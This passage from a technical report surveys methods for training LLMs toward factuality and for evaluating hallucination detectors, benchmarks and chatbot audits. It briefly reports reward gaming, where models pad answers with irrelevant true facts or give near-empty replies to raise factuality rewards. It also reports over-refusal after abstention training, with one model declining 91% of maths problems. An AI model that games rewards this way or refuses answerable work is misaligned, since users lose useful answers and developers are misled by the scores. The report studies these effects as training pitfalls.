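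The choice also depends on which score the developer uses. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on four sets of factual questions with and without retrieved documents. With retrieval, its correct answers rose from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its wrong answers also rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because it declined only 8% of questions instead of 15%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, retrieval cut wrong answers from 61.4% to 46.5%. A team that tuned its retrieval settings on one model would have to check them again on the next.

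### Training on pairs of answers

Selection can only find the best of the existing options. To get a better model, developers can turn the labels into a training signal.

One of the early recipes, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), used pairs of answers to the same prompt:

1. Choose 355 well-known people, 296 for training and 59 for testing.
2. Have the model write ten short biographies of each person.
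3. Score every biography for truthfulness, for example by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports.
4. Pair up the biographies of the same person, and mark the one with the higher score as preferred. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so 296 people give up to 13,320 pairs, minus the ties.
5. Train the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For each pair it minimizes

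loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)) ] )

Here P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and P₀ is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was at the start and the rejected answer becomes less likely.

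Training a model on more accurate answers from elsewhere can make it hallucinate more. In *FLAME* (2024), a model wrote biographies with the help of retrieved documents. These were more factual than the ones it wrote from memory, yet fine-tuning on them produced a less factual model. DPO with the retrieval-based biographies as the preferred answers made the model hallucinate even more. This is likely because such text contains facts the model never learned, so it learns to state things it can't recall. Training on pairs of the model's own answers largely avoids this.

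Whole-answer pairs also don't identify which sentences are true. If the preferred biography contains two false sentences and the rejected one contains eight true ones, DPO makes those false sentences more likely and those true ones less likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by using sentence labels, so the model learns only from the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

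DPO can make a model's answers more factual but worse in other ways. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,700 pairs of answers after a first round of fine-tuning. The average share of supported claims across six test sets rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. The researchers had matched the lengths of the paired answers to within 10% to keep the model from learning to write less.

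### Rewards from claim checks

DPO usually trains on pairs collected beforehand, so the model never gets feedback on the new kinds of answers it starts to write. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes answers throughout training, and a program scores each one. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

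Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used this method with a reward based on VeriScore, a program that extracts the checkable claims from an answer and looks for evidence with Google. Llama 4 wrote their 7,000 training questions, imitating a mixture of real user requests and LongFact prompts. The reward for an answer with *T* claims, of which *F* have support, is

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

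The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. In the newsroom example from the section on scoring, the first term is 0.76 for the longer summary (16 of 20 claims correct) and 0.82 for the shorter one (9 of 10). If μ is 0.1 and the judge prefers the longer summary, but not the shorter one, to the original model's, the longer one scores higher, at 0.86 to 0.82.

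These are the averages on the six test sets for different versions of the reward:

| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
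| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision but the worst answers, because the model padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In one early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A team that looked only at factuality scores would have picked the model trained with this reward.

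The paper's main model uses precision and relevance, with no weight on detail. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared the five versions on the same six test sets they use for their main results, so those sets partly served as validation data. Choosing among five versions could easily explain a one-point gap between two rows, but not a 23-point gain.

The gains extend beyond prompts like those used in training. Precision rose by 19 points on LongFact, whose prompts had served as examples for the training questions, and by 33 points on the hard part of FACTORY, a set of difficult, human-checked prompts. But all these figures come from versions of VeriScore, and nobody checked the answers by hand, so some of the gain may reflect what VeriScore accepts rather than greater accuracy.

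### One error and the reward is zero

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A checking model compares the whole answer with retrieved passages and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. An answer with 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, has a 36% chance of getting the reward. Adding a claim with a 50% chance of being right would halve that, so the model being trained learns to leave such claims out.

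They trained Qwen3-8B on real user questions and tested it on other datasets:

| Qwen3-8B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims per biography | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Incorrect claims per biography | 21.2 | 5.0 |
| PopQA, short questions: right / wrong / declined | 20% / 71% / 8% | 18% / 27% / 55% |
| GPQA, hard science questions: right / wrong / declined | 49% / 50% / 1% | 44% / 28% / 28% |

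(The shares of correct and declined answers before training follow from the published error rates and the accuracy on attempted questions.) After training, the biographies contained fewer than half as many claims, but almost all the missing claims were wrong. Training did not reduce the model's knowledge, since its accuracy on PopQA hardly changed when the prompt required an answer.

"I don't know" earns the same reward as a right answer, so the reward by itself favors declining whenever there is any doubt. The model still answers some hard questions because a second term in the training objective, the KL penalty, penalizes it for drifting from the original model. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened this penalty in one test, the model wrote very short answers that said little. Teams therefore also have to choose the strength of the penalty on validation data, and choosing it by factuality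 scores alone would make it too weak.

Average performance on ten tests of other abilities, including maths, coding and following instructions, rose from 61.6 to 62.2. However, training was set to stop if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any ability benchmark. That is a sensible use of validation data, but the reported scores appear to come from the same benchmarks, so a large drop was unlikely in the results table.

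Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained the same model with VeriScore as the reward. The retrained model made fewer factual errors than the original, but its score on AlpacaEval, which estimates how often people would prefer its answers, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. They attribute the drop to the reward's partial credit. However, their version of the VeriScore reward seems to have had no relevance term, which corrected a very similar problem in the earlier table. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the all-or-nothing reward works better than plain precision, but it provides little evidence about the full reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

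Neither reward measures whether an answer includes the relevant facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of these facts for each question in advance and rewards the model for including them. It builds the checklist from facts the original model already knows, which should avoid the problem in *FLAME*.

### Rewards for declining to answer

For short questions, developers can reward abstention less than a right answer but more than a wrong one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to 2019. Wei and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, and trained with GRPO on CRAG, a collection of factual questions.

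Because GRPO compares answers within a group, the same reward of 0 for declining can encourage or discourage abstention. If the model answers a question wrongly three times and declines once, the average reward is −0.75, and declining scores 0.75 above it. If it answers correctly three times and declines once, the average is 0.75, and declining scores 0.75 below it. The model therefore learns to decline questions it usually gets wrong and attempt those it usually gets right.

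These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents, except for GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems:

| Questions | Wrong, before and after | Right, before and after | Declined, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (used in training) | 43.5% → 19.4% | 48.8% → 56.6% | 8% → 24% |
| NaturalQuestions | 50.7% → 24.9% | 44.9% → 53.7% | 4% → 21% |
| HotpotQA | 49.0% → 14.9% | 44.6% → 52.3% | 6% → 33% |
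| MuSiQue | 73.0% → 15.9% | 12.5% → 15.0% | 15% → 69% |
| GSM8K | 16.3% → 12.7% | 83.0% → 84.6% | 1% → 3% |

Errors fell at least as much on the other three sets of factual questions as on CRAG, and the model didn't start declining maths problems it could solve. Without retrieval, the gain came entirely from declining to answer. Average accuracy on the four factual sets fell from 32.1% to 31.0% for Llama and from 22.7% to 18.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

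R-Tuning, an older method, shows how badly abstention training can generalize. In Wei and colleagues' implementation, the developer samples 256 answers to each training question. If none is correct, the developer uses "I don't know" as the target answer in ordinary fine-tuning. With retrieval, this cut Llama's errors on CRAG from 43.5% to 33.1% with almost no loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, however, the model declined 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0%, a failure that a team testing only on CRAG would have missed.

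The value of the abstention reward is also a choice. With 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a reward of *a* for declining makes guessing worthwhile above a confidence of (1 + *a*)/2:

| Reward for declining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

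Wei and colleagues consider 0 the best setting, but that setting matches the penalty in their overall score, which subtracts one point per wrong answer. Raising the setting from 0 to 0.5 lowers right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points. The more cautious model, at 0.5, is better for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

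Training with a fixed abstention reward can also stop working entirely. *KARL* (2026) describes runs in which the model abstained more and more early in training. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards equal the group average, and learning stops. *KARL* and *TIAR* (2026) both adjust the incentive to what the model can answer instead of fixing it. A developer who tracks the share of declined questions on a validation set would see this problem early, while they can still go back to an earlier checkpoint.

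### Detectors as rewards

Checking claims with web searches is slow and expensive, so Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used detectors instead. Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, answered the LongFact++ prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled claims in the answers. The detectors were probes trained to predict these labels from Gemma's internal activations.

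When a probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep it, retract it or correct it. Other probes score the retraction or correction, and the reward also includes a separate score for its clarity and relevance. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the model in training to raise its reward by changing its activations instead of its text. Scoring 300 training steps this way cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini with web search.

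The headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of that requires running the detector whenever the model writes:

- Training alone made the model's answers 10% less hallucinatory.
- Putting the corrections into the text while the model was still writing removed another 35% of the original total, because the model made fewer errors in what followed.
- The corrections themselves resolved a further 13%, with the best of 32 attempts chosen for each.

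The probes detected 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36%, and failed to resolve the other 42%.

Training had little effect on the model's other results. The model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), and its scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks stayed within about a point of their earlier values. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The hallucination results are harder to generalize because the test prompts came from LongFact and LongFact++ and resembled the training prompts. Gemini also labelled both the training data and the test answers, so any kind of error it misses would go unlabelled in both. However, Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand, which makes a large distortion less likely.

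### What gets worse when something else improves

Most of these papers measure side effects with general benchmarks. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, instead built a benchmark of 9,448 items that separates errors by cause. (It is unrelated to the probe of the same name.) They compared several changes to Llama-3.1-8B. These are the error rates in percent:

| Type of error | Base model, one example in the prompt | No examples | Three examples | Instruct version | Fine-tuned on maths reasoning |
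|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated knowledge | 43.2 | 43.9 | 43.0 | 38.6 | 67.0 |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 29.6 |
| Ignored instructions | 35.3 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 61.9 |
| Faulty maths reasoning | 95.0 | 95.7 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 89.1 |

Fine-tuning on worked maths problems reduced maths errors by 6 points but raised every other kind of error by 18 to 27 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that methods tend to repair one part of the process at the expense of others. The result shows how much damage a narrow training set can do, but a single set of maths problems is too little evidence to judge reasoning training in general. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in two large reasoning models from early 2025. The share of supported claims was 10 points lower for DeepSeek-R1 and 13 points lower for QwQ-32B than for comparable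 models without reasoning training.

Other differences in the table are too small to mean much. Wu and colleagues write that the instruct version, which was trained to follow instructions, lost some reasoning ability, but the rise from 94.99% to 95.17% on the 559 maths problems is only one extra wrong answer. The number of examples in the prompt also made almost no difference, so these results don't justify choosing three examples over one.

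The same instruct model has a wrong-knowledge rate of 25.5% in the paper's main results, but 38.6% here. The two tests must have used different settings or items, so rates are comparable only within one table. *PRISM* also defines hallucination more broadly than usual, counting any lost mark, including one lost for a reply in the wrong format.

A team that trains its own model should keep a validation set for each ability that matters and decide before training how much decline in each is acceptable. For the newsroom, these sets could test accuracy, coverage of vital facts, length, and whether the model still follows the house style.

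### How a dataset loses its value

A dataset can become useless even if its labels are perfect. Contamination, the presence of its questions or answers in a model's training data, is the best-known cause. Suppose a model can truly answer 60% of a benchmark's questions, but 30% of them were in its training data and it gets 95% of those right. It will score

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 60% = 70.5%

and look much better than it is. This can happen by accident, since developers train on text from the public web, where most benchmarks are available.

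Bang and colleagues report that TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, has become saturated because training data now includes it, so scores are too high to separate good models. They also found that some of its reference answers are wrong. It is still in use, and about a quarter of the items for wrong or outdated knowledge in *PRISM* (471 of 1,933) are labeled TruthfulQA.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) compares established tests with newly generated ones. Model rankings on TruthfulQA and on the new hallucination questions had a Kendall correlation of only 0.29, meaning about 64% of pairs of models ranked in the same order on both, compared with 50% by chance. *SSP-Bench* attributes the weak correlation to TruthfulQA's focus on misconceptions, while the new questions test recall of facts, so the result doesn't prove contamination. A better test for contamination would compare a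 model's scores on old questions and on new ones of the same kind and difficulty. A sharp drop for one model but not for others would suggest that it had been trained on the old ones.

Developers can also make a dataset a less reliable measure without training on it. When they keep a change because it raised a benchmark score, they are selecting on the benchmark, just as they do when choosing among checkpoints, but on a larger scale. As hundreds of teams do this over several years, some of the progress on any popular benchmark will be adaptation to its particular questions and judge.

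### Keeping a dataset useful

There are several ways to slow this down, and all of them cost something in openness or comparability:

| Defence | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep some questions private | Training on the questions, and most tuning to them | Outsiders can't check the labels and have to trust the owner |
| Generate new questions for each test | Memorizing particular questions and answers | Scores vary with the questions drawn, and the generator can make mistakes |
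| Publish corrected or harder versions | Wrong reference answers and saturation | Old and new scores aren't comparable |
| Ask about events after the model's training data ends | Answering from memory | The questions expire as newer models train on later data |

Private questions protect a benchmark best when its owner has no model being tested on it. Google, by contrast, owns a factuality benchmark that tests its own models. Keeping the answers secret isn't enough, because every evaluation of a commercial model sends the questions to the company that runs the model.

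Correcting a dataset doesn't remove contamination if the questions stay the same. SimpleQA Verified has better reference answers than SimpleQA, but a model that memorized the original dataset will still have memorized most of the answers in the new version. A team that wants to compare results across versions can run one old model on both. If that model makes errors on 20% of the old version and 26% of the new one, the new version is probably about 6 points harder for models of similar ability.

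The best-developed example of generating questions afresh is HalluLens, from Bang and colleagues. It has three tasks:

- *PreciseWikiQA* asks short factual questions based on Wikipedia.
- *LongWiki* asks for longer answers on Wikipedia topics.
- *NonExistentRefusal* asks about things that don't exist. In one example, a user asks about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and the model praises its collection of novels.

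The first two HalluLens tasks use new questions about Wikipedia text because nearly all advanced models have trained on Wikipedia. A wrong answer therefore shows that the model failed to use something it had seen, which HalluLens counts as an extrinsic hallucination.

Bang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the questions makes results harder to reproduce, so they require a model's score to vary little between generated sets, and less than scores vary between models. Even by chance, a model's scores on two sets of 500 questions can easily differ by a few points. Developers can reduce this problem by giving every candidate model the same newly generated set and publishing the set afterwards so that others can check it.

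A developer can still train a model for the format when the questions are new. Anyone can use the public code to generate 100,000 questions and train on them. The model might then become very good at answering short questions about Wikipedia without becoming any better at summarizing a report.

Recent events are the simplest source of questions a model can't have memorized. But a model without search can't know the answers, so these questions test only whether it declines or invents something. *PRISM* includes questions based on news and paper abstracts from March to November 2025, after the training cutoffs of most models it evaluates. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination for models whose developers don't disclose their cutoffs. Models trained in 2026 may well have seen the material, so those questions now need replacing.

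The newsroom has an easier time because new audit and inquiry reports keep appearing. Before switching models, its editors can take ten reports published since both models' training data ended and compare the current model's summaries with the proposed replacement's. They should test both models on the same reports, because this year's reports may be harder than last year's. After deciding, they can add those ten reports to the validation set and use newer ones for the next test.

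## Testing whether the results carry over to real writing

The newsroom now has a model and perhaps a detector that did well on labelled examples. Reporters will use them on other texts, where the error rate, the ranking of the models, and the detector's accuracy may not hold. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. A model that made errors in 5% of a dataset's summaries might make errors in 20% of the newsroom's and still be the better of two candidates. The detector might miss most of those errors because it learned to recognize a different kind.

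The GPT-5 models' very different results on LongFact and HalluHard suggest that the error rate is the least likely of the three to carry over to real writing. There is more evidence on detectors, and it is more useful to a team choosing one.

### Detectors on unfamiliar datasets

SHAM-Bench, from October 2026, is the broadest test of detectors that mark the wrong words in a text. Huang and Lane ran the same detectors on 6,461 examples from six tasks. These are the word-level F1 scores:

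| Detector | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Oldest summaries | Average of six tasks | Average without RAGTruth's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on RAGTruth | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.357 | 0.518 | 0.367 |
| LettuceDetect, also trained on RAGTruth | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.559 | 0.482 | 0.349 |
| FAVA, trained on artificial errors | 0.761 | 0.310 | 0.228 | 0.381 | 0.306 |
| PsiloQA, trained on artificial errors | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.547 | 0.239 | 0.344 |
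| GPT-5-mini with a prompt | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.514 | 0.498 | 0.460 |

The last column is recalculated from the published scores. RAGTruth supplies 41% of the benchmark, including every example in two of the six tasks, which gives an advantage to detectors trained on it. Without those texts, the RAGTruth detector falls from first place to second, well behind GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's scores also vary less across the six tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.07 against 0.19 for the RAGTruth detector.

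Even within summarization, a different detector scores best on each of the three datasets. Of the 10 possible pairs of detectors, 7 rank in the same order on FaithBench and RAGTruth, but only 3 do on RAGTruth and the oldest summaries. A team that used one of these datasets to pick a detector could easily have picked a poor one for another.

Some of the RAGTruth detector's drop on FaithBench may come from different annotation rules. Some datasets mark as few words as possible and others mark whole phrases, and the yes-or-no version of FaithBench counts additions as hallucinations even when its annotators called them benign. But the detector's sentence-level score falls just as steeply, from 0.845 to 0.349, so disagreement over where a span begins and ends can't be the main cause. Relabeling 100 FaithBench summaries under RAGTruth's guideline and scoring the detector again would measure the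 effect of the rules.

The scoring method probably contributes too, because it gives high scores to a detector that rarely marks anything when most texts contain no hallucinations, as in RAGTruth's summaries. FaithBench's share of marked words is five times as high as theirs. The scoring method may also explain why FAVA scored 0.761 on RAGTruth's summaries but only 0.235 on FAVABench, its own developers' dataset. Huang and Lane suggest instead that RAGTruth's texts resemble FAVA's training examples.

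Trained detectors also tend to flag errors about as often as errors appeared in their training data. The RAGTruth detector marks few words in any dataset, even those with many errors. The PsiloQA detector, trained on examples of which 96% contained a hallucination, flags nearly everything. Huang and Lane therefore advise developers to include enough examples of rare errors while still considering how common errors will be in use.

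The form of the source can matter as much as the topic. AlignScore, which was trained to compare sentences with prose, had a sentence-level F1 of 0.745 on biographies but 0.290 on descriptions written from structured records, where about three-quarters of its flags were false alarms. A company that generates customer letters from a database should therefore test detectors on database records, even if it can find a prose dataset about the same products.

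Prompted judges' scores depend on how much they reason before answering. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5-mini's average from 0.425 to 0.498 and raised the average of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 0.298 to 0.442. On texts with no marked errors, Qwen3-4B scored 0.13 without reasoning and 0.67 with it, because it flagged fewer correct statements. If a team validates a judge with reasoning on and then turns reasoning off to save money, the validation result no longer applies.

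### Detectors trained separately for each task

Another large comparison keeps the labelling method fixed. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four main models from the Llama and Qwen families. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who made HaluEval.) Each model wrote its own answers, and GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer as correct, hallucinated or a refusal. These are some of the AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B:

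| Detector | Questions | RAGTruth | Summaries | Maths | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, a probe of the model's activations | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| PRISM, a probe with a special prompt | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity, how unlikely the model found its own words | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
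| The model's stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

SAPLMA is excellent at detecting wrong calls to software tools but mediocre on summaries. No detector scored above 0.70 on summaries with any of the four models, which is discouraging for newsroom use. However, each summary is a single sentence about a BBC article, and GPT-4o-mini's labels may account for some of the difficulty.

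These results show how much accuracy varies between tasks, but they don't test whether a detector trained on one task works on another. Li and colleagues split each dataset into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data, so each trained detector was tested on a task it had been trained on. A detector would probably do worse on a new task without retraining.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found SAPLMA and PRISM worse than guessing when the probed model read answers written by others, which left open whether the probes would work on a model's own answers. In the RAGTruth column of Li and colleagues' test, the probed model wrote the answers itself, and both probes scored about 0.8. Probing the model that wrote the text can therefore work on RAGTruth's prompts, although Li and colleagues also used labels from GPT-4o-mini instead of human ones.

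Access to a model's internals didn't guarantee better detection. For Llama-3.2-3B, detectors that used only text averaged 0.661, those that used word probabilities 0.665, and those that used internal states 0.659. Differences this small mean little, especially as the results table has some oddities. For Qwen3-8B, perplexity and a related entropy score match to two decimals in four of the eight groups of tasks, which looks like a copying error. Many of the more than 500 scores are close to 0.5, and some should have fallen below it by chance, but none did. This is possibly because Li and colleagues reversed scores that ranked answers the wrong way round, which would make a useless detector look slightly useful.

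### From short answers to long texts, and back

Short answers are much cheaper to label than long ones, so it would be convenient if a detector trained on trivia also worked on reports. Obeso and colleagues tested this with linear probes that score each token. They trained some on long answers and others on short answers to TriviaQA questions:

- On short answers, the probes trained on long text came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on short answers.
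- On long text, the probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind, however many short examples they had.

A likely reason is that a trivia answer contains one fact, while in a long text the probe must pick out a wrong date among dozens of correct details. The filtered trivia data also lacked borderline cases. A team that will use a detector on long documents should spend its labelling budget on them.

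Validation on short answers can also favour the wrong method. These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B, with probes trained on both long and short answers:

| Method | TriviaQA, short answers | LongFact, long answers | HealthBench, long medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next token (entropy) | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Variation in meaning across sampled answers (semantic entropy) | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
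| Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Probe with extra trained weights inside the model (LoRA) | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Entropy scores 11 points lower than the linear probe on long answers, but a team choosing between them on TriviaQA would take entropy because it scores slightly higher there and needs no training.

The probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, although they had not seen HealthBench's medical prompts in training. They also reached 0.85 to 0.88 on maths problems, which have no names or dates to get wrong. They transferred much better than the RAGTruth detector did to SHAM-Bench, but HealthBench was an easier test in one respect. Claude labelled names, dates and references by searching the web for both HealthBench and the training texts, so the labelling rules stayed the same when the topic changed. SHAM-Bench changes both the topic and the rules.

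The probes also worked on text from other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. Detectors checked small models' text more accurately than large models' text, perhaps because a small model can't identify an obscure fact as true if it never learned it. A newsroom that uses a small open model to check a stronger one should expect extra false alarms on obscure but correct details.

Obeso and colleagues do not consider the probes ready for real use. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the best ones caught about 70% of the made-up details in long text. They also tried stopping Llama-3.3-70B whenever a probe raised an alarm on SimpleQA's questions. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it raised the share of attempted questions it got right, but preventing a meaningful number of wrong answers also meant losing about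 half of the correct ones. The same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on TriviaQA, so even a near-perfect score on one set of short questions does not guarantee good results on another.

The probes are also poor at detecting false relations between real things. For example, "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics" names a real person, year and prize but combines them incorrectly. The labels sometimes cover such phrases, but the probes mainly learned to find invented names, dates and references.

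### Models on short answers, long answers and other benchmarks

It is harder to tell whether a model's own accuracy carries over from short answers to long ones, because the two usually contain different facts. With a short question, the questioner chooses the fact. In a long answer, the model can select facts it recalls reliably, which raises its accuracy, but a request for more detail may force it to include facts it recalls poorly. Zhao and colleagues studied response length and found that longer answers had a lower share of supported claims, mainly because the models ran out of facts they could recall reliably.

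Qwen3-8B's results before and after the all-or-nothing training by Chen, Asai and colleagues show how differently the two rates can move:

| Qwen3-8B | Short questions: share of attempts that were wrong | Biographies: share of claims that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78% | 71% |
| After training | 60% | 37% |

(The percentages are calculated from the counts in the section on training.) Both rates fell, so the results on short questions correctly predicted an improvement. But an estimate based on them would have been far too low for biographies, where the model could leave out doubtful claims.

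Shorter answers aren't always more accurate. The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, tested models on questions about government services, such as how Capital Gains Tax works. When the models were given examples to follow, they wrote shorter but less accurate answers, and the official gov.uk site supported fewer of them. The examples may have changed more than the length, so the result doesn't establish that shorter answers caused the errors. It does show that a team can't rely on tests of a prompt without examples if it adds examples before release.

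The editors can easily run a matched test on the newsroom's reports. They ask the model separately about each of the 25 facts they listed for a report, then check whether its summary gets the same facts right. If the model gives the correct final injury count when asked but the provisional one in its summary, it can find the right figure but fails to select it when summarizing. A dataset containing only questions would not reveal that mistake.

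Agreement between benchmarks is also modest where someone has measured it. In *SSP-Bench*'s comparison, about one in three pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on TruthfulQA and on the newly generated questions. Two tests of the same task may agree more closely, but this result does not support using a single hallucination ranking for every kind of writing.

### What audits of chatbots can tell a team

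Audits use questions that people might really ask, so they are closer to everyday use than most benchmarks. Their error rates still depend heavily on the questions and on what the auditors count as an error.

Two audits from 2026 measured errors in chatbots' answers about elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which tested seven chatbots on real voter questions. In October, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

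The chatbots and questions differed, and so did the bar for an error, since the nonprofit counted only clear ones. Forum AI also graded the answers with its own AI model, and false alarms by a grader can inflate a low error rate enormously. If 5.1% of answers were truly wrong, a grader with the recall and false alarm rate of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge from the section on thresholds would report

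0.856 × 5.1% + 0.205 × 94.9% = 23.8%

Forum AI's grader may be much better than this, but nobody can interpret the 36% without knowing its false alarm rate.

The audits agree more on where the errors occur. The nonprofit found outdated or inaccurate information in 13.9% of answers about how to vote. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* reports that when Forum AI later tested eight chatbots, they made more errors on questions about voting administration than on questions about candidates. In one case, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, when the actual deadline is a week earlier.

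An average across products also hides the differences that matter most for a choice. On questions about voting, NPR gives error rates of about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven chatbots answered equally many of these questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the best average on HalluHard, so a team that picked a voter-information tool from that ranking might have chosen badly. (The Claude versions and settings probably differed, so this is a warning about rankings and not a measured reversal.)

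The largest audit examined news answers. Journalists from 22 organizations rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The study covered 18 countries and 14 languages, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had sourcing problems and 20% had accuracy problems.

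The 45% is often used as a hallucination rate, but it also covers missing context and opinion presented as fact. The 20% is closer to a hallucination rate, although it includes outdated information. An earlier BBC study found significant issues in 51% of answers, according to Tech.co's *Study: Half of AI Answers About News Contain 'Significant Issues'*. The fall from 51% to 45% is weak evidence of progress, because the second study added many countries and languages. To measure progress, the auditors would have to ask both generations of assistants the same questions and judge the answers by the same rules.

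Some audits don't report an error rate. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking chatbots about false claims it was about to debunk. It found 39 major errors in five months, such as three models accepting a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real. The error rate can't be calculated without the number of answers checked, since 39 errors would be about 20% of 200 answers but about 2% of 2,000. The 39 errors are also list entries, some of which cover wrong answers from four models. The questions were unusually hard because they concerned fakes that were fooling people at the time.

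The list is still a useful source of test cases, but its questions can quickly become easier. Several models gave corrected answers after Full Fact published its articles, sometimes citing them. A dataset built from last month's fact checks may therefore measure whether a chatbot can find a fact check that did not exist when users first asked the question.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and OpenAI raised a similar objection about access to ChatGPT. Google retested the claims on the public Gemini site and reported that Gemini consistently debunked them. But it ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when at least some of the fact checks were online, so the results don't show what users saw earlier. The general objection is still fair, because search, safeguards and hidden instructions can differ between a company's website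 and its developer access. Innovating for the Public Good addressed it properly by comparing the two for Claude, and found similar results.

### Asking the same question every day

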